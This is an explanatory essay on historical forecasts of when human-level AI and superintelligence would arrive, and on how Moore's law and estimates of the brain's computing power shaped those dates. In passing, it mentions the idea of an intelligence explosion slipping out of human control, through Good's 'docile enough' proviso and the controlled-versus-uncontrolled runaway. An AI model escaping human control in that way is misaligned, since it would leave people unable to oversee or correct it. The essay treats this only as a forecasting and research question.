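# Forecasts of when superintelligence would arrive, and the part Moore's law played in them

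## What the forecasts were about and what Moore's law says

Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. Bostrom, a philosopher, was one of a small group of roboticists, philosophers and futurists who tried, from the late 1980s to the 2000s, to work out when one would arrive. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then calculated when computers would match it. They relied on Moore's law for the rate at which computers were improving. The law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, describes a regularity in the growth of computer chips. Later forecasters mostly extrapolated other quantities, such as the total computation that developers use to produce an AI system. Expected dates moved later for a time, then earlier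 again in the years after 2017.

People in the field call such an estimate a timeline. It gives one person's or group's view of when a stated level of AI will arrive, often as probabilities spread over many years. The stated level matters because the forecasters were not all predicting the same event.

### The events that forecasters dated

Human-equivalent hardware is a computer whose operations per second match an estimate of the brain's, whether or not anyone can program it to think. Given that estimate, a hardware trend is enough to predict when such a computer will exist, but not when later milestones such as superintelligence will be reached.

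Human-level AI is a machine that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, said it would require hardware, software, and input and output devices. He thought the cameras and robot arms of the day were already good enough for input and output. He could forecast hardware by extrapolating a curve, but for software he had only what he called plausibility arguments, chiefly that neuroscientists were making quick progress and that programmers could copy what they found.

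Superintelligence is a further step, and Bostrom's definition of it is demanding. It requires scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that beats everyone only at chess doesn't qualify. Companies and the scientific community don't qualify either, because they aren't single intellects, even though they can do things no individual can. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious.

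"The singularity" is a vaguer term. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technological progress and people's existing models of the world stop working. He thought AI was one of several ways to reach that point. Others included biological improvement of the human brain and very close links between people and computers. A predicted date for the singularity is therefore not strictly a prediction about AI, though most readers have taken it as one.

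AI that is dangerous to people has no fixed place in the sequence. A system with a few narrow skills could do great harm well before it matched people in general ability, and a superintelligence might do no harm if its makers could control it. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, recommended ways to make a controlled runaway in machine intelligence more likely relative to an uncontrolled one, which assumes that both are possible. Treating a forecast date for superintelligence as a date for catastrophe therefore requires a separate argument about control.

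Bostrom's 1998 paper shows how a forecast about hardware can be mistaken for a forecast of superintelligence. He calculated that the best supercomputers would match the brain's power between 2004 and 2008 on a low estimate of that power, and between 2015 and 2024 on a high one. But the paper's title refers to superintelligence, and in the abstract he promised the case for expecting superhuman AI "within the first third of the next century". In a 2005 postscript, he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the low estimate, which was within the forecast period, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and that, all things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

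Vinge predicted in his abstract that humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he based the thirty-year figure largely on the steady trend in computer hardware. Later, though not in the abstract, he conceded that the software would probably be tricky, in which case self-aware machines would have to wait for hardware substantially more powerful than the brain.

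### Good's argument of 1965

Many writers put superintelligence soon after human-level AI, mostly because of an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quoted this proviso in full, but it is sometimes omitted, as in organism.earth's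 online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, which ends the sentence just before it.

Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. A few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had made a bolder guess of 1978, "for what it is worth". In that essay he counted about ten billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, with perhaps a hundred dendrites each, but he used the count to estimate what the machine would cost, and he had no trend in hardware growth from which to estimate a date.

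Good's 1965 argument has a gap that matters for timelines. It starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so strictly it covers only what happens after superintelligence. Getting there from human-level AI requires a further claim, that machines only as capable as human designers would speed up the work a lot. Good had sketched that step in 1962. In his sketch, people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, spend slightly more to get "the baby Newton", educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

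Bostrom later gave other reasons for the step. Faster processors would make the same AI think faster even if nobody improved its software. Bostrom estimated that if processor speed doubled every two years, machines could think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years of human-level AI (seven doublings make 128). Bostrom also pointed out that if an AI became eminent in a field, later ones could load its program or learned connection strengths and skip the training, which no human student can do.

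Vinge called a mind that is only faster "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it captured what mattered. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of living. Bostrom himself allowed that AI research might run into diminishing returns once researchers had made the easiest advances, and said there seemed to be no clear way to predict this. I. J. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong. Better designers do produce better designs, but if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the explosion could be slow or could stop. These forecasts assumed a short interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, and none of the writers had a measurement to support that assumption.

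### Three meanings of Moore's law

Moore's law was originally a claim about the economics of chip making. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) observed that putting more components on a chip lowers the cost per component, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost rises again. The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was about 50 in 1965. Moore noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year, saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on only five data points, covering 1959 to 1964.

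In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) compared the chips of 1975 with his forecast of ten years earlier. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip (sixteen doublings make 65,536). He now expected growth to slow toward a doubling every two years by the end of the decade (passage reprinted by WikiChip). In the strict sense, Moore's law is this regular doubling of the number of components on a chip.

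Many people use the name "Moore's law" for the growth in processor speed. Bostrom opened his 1998 discussion this way, saying that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. The eighteen-month figure is not Moore's. LessWrong's wiki page *Moore's law* credits it to David House, another Intel executive, who was talking about the overall performance of chips. For decades the confusion did little harm, because the number of components on a chip and the speed of processors rose together. As Moore had noted in 1965, a circuit with smaller parts can run faster on the same power per unit of area. The two stopped rising together in the 2000s, when clock speeds levelled off.

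The third meaning is price-performance, the amount of computation that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. Bostrom argued for this meaning in a note to the 1998 paper, where he admitted that it is not clear exactly what Moore's law says. The doubling time might be one year, two years, or whatever the latest data showed, and the quantity that doubles might be density or speed. Since engineers might find ways to get more computing power without shrinking transistors, he proposed restating the law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar and keeping the old name. In a postscript of 2000, he justified this measure by pointing out that supercomputer builders were getting their gains by wiring together many processors, so what mattered for superintelligence was how much computing power, say, 100 million dollars would buy.

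This is the right quantity for forecasting AI, or at least the closest of the three. But Moore's data were on chips, and calling the new claim Moore's law gives it the old one's reputation even though it depends on different things. Two people can agree on every fact and still argue about whether Moore's law is dead, because one means transistors and the other means dollars.

Price-performance also leaves out the budget. A researcher's computing power is price-performance multiplied by money, and the two can move in opposite directions. In a passage that Bostrom quoted, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how AI researchers used ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s. Computers got much cheaper over those years, but the typical AI machine stayed at about one million instructions per second.

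### Why the doubling time matters

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. Bostrom used twelve and eighteen months in 1998 and, as a conservative figure, two years in 2000. Over thirty years, a quantity grows about a billionfold if it doubles every twelve months, a millionfold if it doubles every eighteen months, and 33,000-fold if it doubles every two years.

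| Doubling time | Doublings in 30 years | Growth over 30 years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30 | about 1,070,000,000 times | 10 years |
| 18 months | 20 | about 1,050,000 times | 15 years |
| 24 months | 15 | about 33,000 times | 20 years |

A forecaster who counts on twelve months and gets twenty-four ends up, after thirty years, with a computer about 33,000 times weaker than planned.

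The forecasters ran this arithmetic backwards, from a target to a date. If C is the power of today's computer, B the power of the brain and d the doubling time, the wait is

wait = d × log₂(B / C)

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's estimated computing power, so even large errors in that estimate move the date relatively little. Underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast ten doublings too early, or ten to twenty years depending on the doubling time, d. The time until the forecast date is proportional to d. With Bostrom's high estimate of the brain's computing power, a doubling time of twelve months gave 2015 and one of eighteen months gave 2024.

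These forecasts assume that Moore's law continues to hold. Moore had predicted that it would hold for ten years, and Bostrom called it an observed regularity that could stop at any time. In the 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that it had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, or after 2012, so his own later dates lay outside the range in which he trusted the method.

### Units, and the difference between running a mind and training one

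Brains and computers are commonly compared in operations per second. The older literature usually uses MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Bostrom put a good personal computer of 2000 at about a thousand MIPS and the fastest supercomputer at about ten million, compared with typical estimates of 100 million to 100 billion MIPS for the brain. More recent work uses floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations such as addition and multiplication on decimal numbers. Conversions between the two units are rough because an instruction and a FLOP are different amounts of work. FLOP per second measures how fast a machine works, while FLOP alone measures the total work it has done.

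That difference matters because running a mind requires a certain number of operations per second, while training one requires a total number of operations. Nearly all the early calculations were about how fast a computer must run to keep pace with a brain. But a brain also has to learn before it can do much. Bostrom expected that copying the brain's methods would produce something with a toddler's ability to learn, which people would then have to teach. Suppose a machine needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to keep pace with a person and twenty years of experience to become a competent adult. Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so its education takes about 6 × 10²² operations. Its makers can wait twenty years, or they can buy twenty times the hardware and finish in one year, if the teaching can go that fast.

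The example also assumes that the machine learns as efficiently as a child, and in 1998 there was no good reason to expect that. Bostrom remarked that with backpropagation, the usual method for training artificial neural networks, training time tended to increase dramatically with the size of the network. But the makers need to educate the machine only once, since they can copy the result.

Training compute is the total number of operations developers use to produce a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system. Algorithmic progress is the reduction over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a method that gets the same result with a third of the operations, that is a threefold gain. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A developer who uses ten times as many operations as before,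 with the threefold better method, raises effective compute thirtyfold, even if chip prices have not changed.

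## Calculations from the computing power of the brain, 1988 to 2009

Hans Moravec had spent years writing programs that let robots see, and he used that experience to estimate the computing power of the brain. Nobody could say how many operations a thought takes, so he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which does a job that robot programs also did. He counted the instructions those programs needed and scaled up from the retina to the whole brain. Bostrom took his low estimate from this calculation and got his high one, which is a thousand times larger, by counting the signals that pass between neurons.

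### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina's output. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain, and each carries signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of it does as much computing per cubic centimetre, matching it takes 100 million MIPS:

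10⁶ detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second (retina)

10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second (brain)

The first line rests on anatomy and on working programs. The second is much shakier. *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec's first book on the subject, put the brain at ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. The estimate for the retina was the same billion per second, which *The Universal Robot* compared to the power of a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a look back at his own forecasts, Moravec explained that he had scaled up by the number of neurons in 1988 and switched to volume in the 1990s.

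That choice could have made an even bigger difference. The 1998 paper puts 100 million neurons in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only a thousand. Scaling by neuron count would have given 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special-purpose chips to examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so for chess alone Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, their close match supported the estimate.

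This is a weak check, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess. In the same paper, Moravec put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than a hundred-trillionth of the power he assigned to the brain. If efficiency can be that low for arithmetic, it could easily be one in thirty thousand for chess, and the same match would then support an estimate of the brain's power a thousand times higher.

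Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second was for very efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, because a neuron can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. Human-equivalent hardware at this level is therefore useful only to someone who knows how to write such efficient programs.

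### Bostrom's estimate from the signals between neurons

For his high estimate, Bostrom assumed that programmers would have to simulate every neuron separately. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (connections to other neurons) that each one has, the rate at which signals cross them, and the information in each signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

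The exact product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems to be highly redundant. Large groups of neurons often have to fire together to keep a signal from being lost in noise. He acknowledged that the estimate might need to be higher because whether a neuron fires can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Simulating it in steps of one millisecond instead of ten would multiply the estimate by ten, but he noted that this would move the date by only three to five years.

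He also defended the low estimate against the objection that the retina might be unusually inefficient. He argued that evolution has had a long time to optimise a task as basic as edge detection, so the retina is probably less redundant than the cortex, where higher thought happens. If so, scaling up from the retina overstates the computing power needed to do the brain's work.

Bostrom himself saw a difficulty with the low estimate. For 10¹⁴ operations to be enough, programmers must know how to replace a module of a thousand neurons with something that takes much less computation. He thought they would probably learn this at about the time they learned to wire up simulated neurons correctly. But if they had to build a whole brain first to find out how the modules work, the reduction would come only after human-level AI already existed. The range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ therefore partly reflects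 how much programmers might know about programming a mind.

Later estimates, several of which Grace (2015) collected for the research project AI Impacts, widened the range. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. They got 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for one that includes the electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ for one that also includes their chemistry. Workshop participants had judged these three levels the most plausible.

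| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, scaled up by neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil | Functional emulation of human intelligence | 10¹⁶ |
| Bostrom, 1998, high estimate | Signals between neurons | 10¹⁷ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation of spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation with the cells' electrical behaviour | 10²² |
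| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation with the cells' chemistry | 10²⁵ |

The estimates at the top and bottom of the table measure different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the power needed to copy the brain. A copy might have to include a lot of chemistry that a program written from scratch could leave out. The emulation figures are therefore better read as the computing power AI would need if its makers understood the parts of the brain but not what they are for.

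### From an estimate to a date

Adding a starting date to the formula for the wait gives the forecast:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required power / present power)

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. His low estimate is about 67 times that, or six doublings, and his high estimate is about 67,000 times that, or sixteen doublings. The table compares the formula's results with his published dates and adds a row for the high estimate before rounding.

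| Required power | Doublings | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | about January 2004 | about January 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | December 2013 | December 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 17.3 | April 2015 | December 2023 | |

For the high estimate, the formula gives dates one to two years earlier than Bostrom's. He did not show his calculation, but the unrounded figure reproduces his dates almost exactly, so he probably used it. The discrepancy makes little difference, because multiplying the requirement by two and a half delays the forecast by only sixteen months to two years.

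Bostrom's dates are for the best supercomputer in the world. He expected leading AI laboratories to have the same computing power up to ten years later, depending on funding. Under his high estimate, that could be as late as 2034.

The choice of doubling time affected the result much more. Both Bostrom and Moravec believed that the doubling time had shrunk from two years in the decades after the war to eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve months in the late 1990s. In their fastest scenarios, they assumed that the late-1990s rate would continue for decades. With a two-year doubling time, the same sixteen doublings would have taken until the end of 2029.

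In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed that computing power would double every two years, yet he expected computers to reach the high estimate of 10¹⁷ operations per second before 2019. He must have started from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM planned to have running by about 2005 at over 10¹⁵ operations per second. Getting from there to 10¹⁷ takes 6.6 doublings, which leads to 2018. Had he started from the fastest machine in 2000, at about 10¹³, he would have got 2027. So he applied his cautious doubling time only to the years after 2005, and relied on IBM's plans for the faster growth before then. The fastest computer in October 2005, Blue Gene/L, had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴, about a quarter of the planned figure.

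### Who would pay for the hardware

Moravec thought supercomputers were a poor guide to when machines with human abilities would arrive. In 1998 the largest could already do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. He estimated that they were within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human mind, and that their successors ten years later would be more than powerful enough. But he saw no reason why anyone would devote a twenty-million-dollar machine to building one artificial person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", especially since the owners needed these machines for physical simulations that nothing cheaper could do. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and suggested a price of about $1,000 for the computer.

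Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots to appear in the 2020s, and home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. His forecast allowed for slower growth than the twelve-month doubling of performance he described at the time. He put the power available to individual AI and robotics programs in 1998 at 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million would take 17.6 doublings. Doubling every twelve months would get there by about 2016, and doubling every eighteen months by 2024.

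The figure of $1,000 is hard to justify. Grace calculated that a $1,000 computer that did useful work for forty hours a week over a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour, while the person it replaced might earn several hundred times as much. She argued that someone would build such a machine by the time the hardware cost about a million dollars, which is what three years of nonstop labour would be worth at around $50 an hour. Raising the price limit a thousandfold brings the forecast date forward by a bit more than a decade.

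Both thresholds are based on a buyer who wants one worker. But the makers of an AI system can copy it, so the first copy is worth far more to them than one person's labour. Laboratories later spent far more than twenty million dollars on training single models. Moravec's work contained every part of this argument. He imagined large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in a robot, that would work through huge sets of training examples under human supervision. The makers would then copy the resulting programs into many robots with modest processors.

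One year on such a factory computer would provide as much computing as a thousand years on one robot. Moravec didn't calculate how much training a humanlike mind would need, so he had no date for when the factory could supply it. He instead predicted when the robot's computer would be available, and a low price does matter for that machine.

### Why they expected the software to follow

Neither Moravec nor Bostrom believed that a fast enough computer would start to think without the right software, so each gave a different reason to expect that software at about the same time as the hardware.

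Moravec argued that thirty years of slow progress showed little about how hard AI was, because researchers had been working with only the computing power of an insect's nervous system. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but shrinking budgets kept AI researchers near 1 MIPS. After 1990 there was no cheaper class of machine to switch to, and the power available to AI programs began to double every year.

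He could cite programs that had improved as computers got faster. In robot vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow complex grey patches, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. Programs that read printed text used hand-designed features at 10 MIPS and learned new typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years.

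Chess was the best comparison because it escaped the freeze in computing power. Computer companies lent their biggest machines to chess programmers for the publicity, and a computer went on to beat the world champion. Moravec attributed the rise of chess programs to a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that computers could explore.

All this is good evidence that too little computing power had held AI back, but much weaker evidence that computing power was all AI needed. Moravec's examples are tasks that people had managed to program, so they can't show how many other tasks still needed new ideas. He said he would be proved wrong if computers matched the computing power of the whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skills. Brains would then have to have some ability that computers lack. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote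 that there was no evidence yet of such an ability.

Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience. His "wild guess" was that in about fifteen years, by 2012, researchers would know enough about the brain's basic principles to implement them in a computer, even without understanding everything about the brain. If the brain uses only a few learning rules and starts out with a fairly simple structure, programmers could copy those and let the system learn the rest from cameras and microphones.

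For this he needed the newborn brain to be simple, and he had evidence that it was. After researchers rerouted visual signals into the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. Young children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over. These findings suggest that much of the cortex is general-purpose tissue shaped by experience. They don't reveal the learning rules, and the guess of fifteen years rested mostly on progress in computational neuroscience since 1982.

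Bostrom doubted that backpropagation, the method engineers were already using, would be enough. It scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, and it required feedback on the size and direction of every output neuron's error. He didn't see where such detailed feedback would come from outside specialised tasks. He placed more hope in Hebbian learning, a more biologically realistic rule that needs no such feedback, though he granted that it would have to be combined with other rules. He was right that learning would matter more than hand-coding, but developers later got backpropagation to work in far larger networks without first finding out how the brain learns.

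### How the two men revised their forecasts

Bostrom added four postscripts to his 1998 paper. The first two, from 1998 and 2000, are mostly good news about hardware. The US Department of Energy had ordered a supercomputer from IBM that would perform 10¹³ operations per second in 2000, which was on or slightly above the trend line. In August 2000 he wrote that progress seemed somewhat faster than expected, at least in hardware, and that progress in software was harder to quantify.

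By 2005, the fastest supercomputer had passed Bostrom's low estimate, and he had new evidence for both low and high figures. Researchers had reproduced the early stages of hearing in a computer, and scaling up from their work again gave about 10¹⁴ operations per second, in agreement with Moravec. But a Swiss institute and IBM had just launched the Blue Brain project to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great detail. Bostrom calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two orders of magnitude above his own high estimate. He concluded only that, if the project succeeded, it would establish an upper bound on the computing power needed.

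He kept his dates for hardware but changed how he wanted readers to interpret the paper. In the last postscript, of March 2008, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He also reported somewhat more interest in general AI than a few years before, but no major breakthrough. Since he had given no probability in 1998, it's impossible to tell whether he had become more doubtful or was only stating a doubt he already had.

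Moravec's forecast hardly changed between 1999 and 2008. In a 1999 article, he wrote that closing the gap between home computers and the brain would take about 30 or 40 years, which means 2029 to 2039. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), which writers often date to 2009, is an updated text of that article. It gives about 20 or 30 years, which means 2028 to 2038. Grace misread the new figure as a lengthening of his forecast. Both versions predict a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

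If he did push the date back, he did so between the 1998 paper, where he forecast home computers as powerful as the brain before 2030, and the article a year later. The later texts also imply slower growth than he had described. In 2008 he put home computers at about 10,000 MIPS, one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power. Closing that gap in 20 to 30 years would take a little over thirteen doublings, or one every 18 to 27 months.

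Moravec also revised, less visibly, how much computing power he thought robots would need. In 1999 he expected the first broadly useful robots by 2010, with "lizardlike" minds of 5,000 MIPS. In the 2008 text he still expected robots with lizardlike minds by 2010, but now put the requirement at 20,000 MIPS. His estimate of the power a utility robot needed to navigate unfamiliar surroundings reliably had risen from 1,000 to 10,000 MIPS. Desktop computers had by then passed the older figures, and the robots had not arrived. Moravec had spent those years building robots, and his company had sold its first dozen by late 2007, so he had direct experience of how much the tasks demanded. But the theory behind his estimates is hard to test when they rise along with the hardware.

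### The objection that hardware is only one of three factors

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a dialogue with an imaginary Moravec. His immediate target was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the brain's computing power in a much more elaborate model. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the long debate that the essay set off.

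According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, his term for roughly human-level AI) depends on three things. One is how much computing power is available, which anyone can graph. Another is how much people know about intelligence and algorithms. The last is how much computing power it takes to build AGI for someone with a given amount of knowledge. In symbols, AGI becomes possible at the first time t when

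C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the computing power available, K is the state of knowledge and R is the power required at that state of knowledge. Moravec's calculation replaces the right-hand side with a constant, the power of the brain. Yudkowsky argued that the brain supplies only one data point, about what evolution needed when it used methods very unlike ours. R presumably falls every year as people learn more, and at some point the rising line and the falling line will cross. But nobody can draw the falling one.

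Yudkowsky imagined Moravec replying that an error of three orders of magnitude in his estimate would move the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky answered that the right date could then just as well be 2000 as 2020, and that correcting the estimate would not fix the method. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one would forecast AGI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful. He held that they use computation just as differently, and that people fail to notice only because they know less about computation.

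He expected that a skilled enough programmer could build a human-equivalent mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, and a typical one fires at most a couple of hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A fast processor can imitate this by doing the steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't in general imitate a fast serial one.

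The analogy with energy goes too far. Moravec could list what vision programs had managed at 1, 10 and 100 MIPS, whereas engineers had no record of machines becoming more capable as they drew more power. His list connects computing power to ability in computers without appealing to biology, but it doesn't show where human ability lies on the scale. For that Moravec had only the brain, so Yudkowsky's objection succeeds on this narrower point. The formula gives a date for human-equivalent hardware, and turning that into a date for AI requires a guess about R.

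Carl Shulman, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that hardware nonetheless deserves most of the attention. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour that goes into AI has grown by only a few. On plausible ways of dividing the credit, he wrote, hardware growth accounts for more of AI's progress than labour growth does. Forecasters should ideally use computing power, labour and time together, but computing power has changed the most. His evidence included experiments that run old and new programs on old and new machines.

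Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that holding labour constant does not hold algorithms constant, because the same number of researchers will keep finding better ones. She asked whether any realistic amount of extra computing power would let an old-fashioned search program match AlphaGo, the Go program built on neural networks, or a 1960s-style chatbot match the language model GPT-3.

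In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave figures on computer chess that show why both sides could find support. He compared Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software would have cut the spending on computing needed to win that championship by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware by a factor of well over a thousand, so hardware contributed more by this measure. But if the goal is to play at the standard of 2015, software looks far more important, because nobody can reach that standard by running the 1995 program on bigger machines. Shulman added that new algorithms, in turn, don't work well on old hardware.

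If researchers usually find suitable algorithms soon after each new generation of machines arrives, a hardware trend is a reasonable guide to when AI will improve, even though hardware alone achieves nothing. Moravec believed roughly this about the 1990s. This assumption would still leave R unknown, and it justifies spreading probability over many years much better than it justifies a single date.

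Christiano also objected to the essay's subtitle, which calls the method a trick that never works. He wrote that anyone who makes that claim should say which other method of the time did better, and his impression was that forecasts of this kind had done relatively well. He admitted he had only skimmed the essay. Shulman also thought Moravec's methods looked good given the difficulty of the problem, though he accepted that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts.

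### What Moravec predicted in 1988

The method's track record depends partly on what Moravec forecast. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Moravec announces, based on *Mind Children*, that "strong AI" will arrive around 2010. Several commenters on the essay disputed this account of Moravec's forecast.

Christiano traced the claim to one sentence in the book, where Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second, enough for a humanlike machine, before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. This is a conditional prediction about hardware. Christiano thought Moravec actually expected AI to have large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide margins, and called Yudkowsky's reading uncharitable.

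Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI forecasts, skimmed the book to check. He found a prediction that a personal computer would have human-equivalent computing power in 40 years, or 2028, and what looked like a claim that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years. He found no earlier or more precise date. Kokotajlo quoted another reader, who took the phrase "human equivalence in 40 years" to mean intelligent machines by 2028, not just the hardware for them.

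The pseudonymous writer gwern, drawing on the 1998 paper, wrote that Moravec had forecast only that cheap hardware would be available in the 2020s. According to gwern, Moravec had treated affordable machines as a precondition for serious research, which would then take some further time to produce results. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have quietly corrected his 1988 prediction in 1998, after ten years in which it had come to look less likely.

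That is possible, but the quoted sentence counts against it, because Moravec was already predicting the $1,000 computer of 2030 in 1988. His own recollection in *Robot Predictions Evolution* also fits the later date. He remembered predicting ten trillion operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and he did not mention a supercomputer of 2010. The price differs from the book's, so his memory was not exact. Still, the evidence favours Christiano and Kokotajlo. In 1988 Moravec expected a supercomputer with the brain's power by 2010 and an affordable one about twenty years later, and he tied humanlike machines to the affordable one.

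## Dated warnings from 1993 to 2011 and the objections of their day

Moravec forecast dates for computers that someone might plausibly install in a robot. From 1993 onwards, other writers used the same growth in hardware to predict when a superhuman intelligence would arrive, and some of them doubted that people would survive it.

### Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030

Vinge's thirty-year forecast ran from 1993 to 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge also gave a range of specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

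He cited *Mind Children* for the hardware trend and reported on a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than people usually assume, in which case computers might fall short by ten orders of magnitude.

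Vinge's range for superhuman intelligence is almost the same as the majority's range for brain-scale hardware. That leaves hardly any time to develop the software, although he expected programmers to make many false starts. He took some confidence from the fact that there were several routes to the same event, so one could succeed if another failed. But by his own account, three of his four routes depended largely on hardware, so slower hardware progress or a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power could delay all three.

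He did describe what would happen if his forecast failed. If neurons were as powerful as the second minority suspected, engineers would find in the early 2000s that they could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Hardware would become very powerful and then level off, and no machine would ever "wake up".

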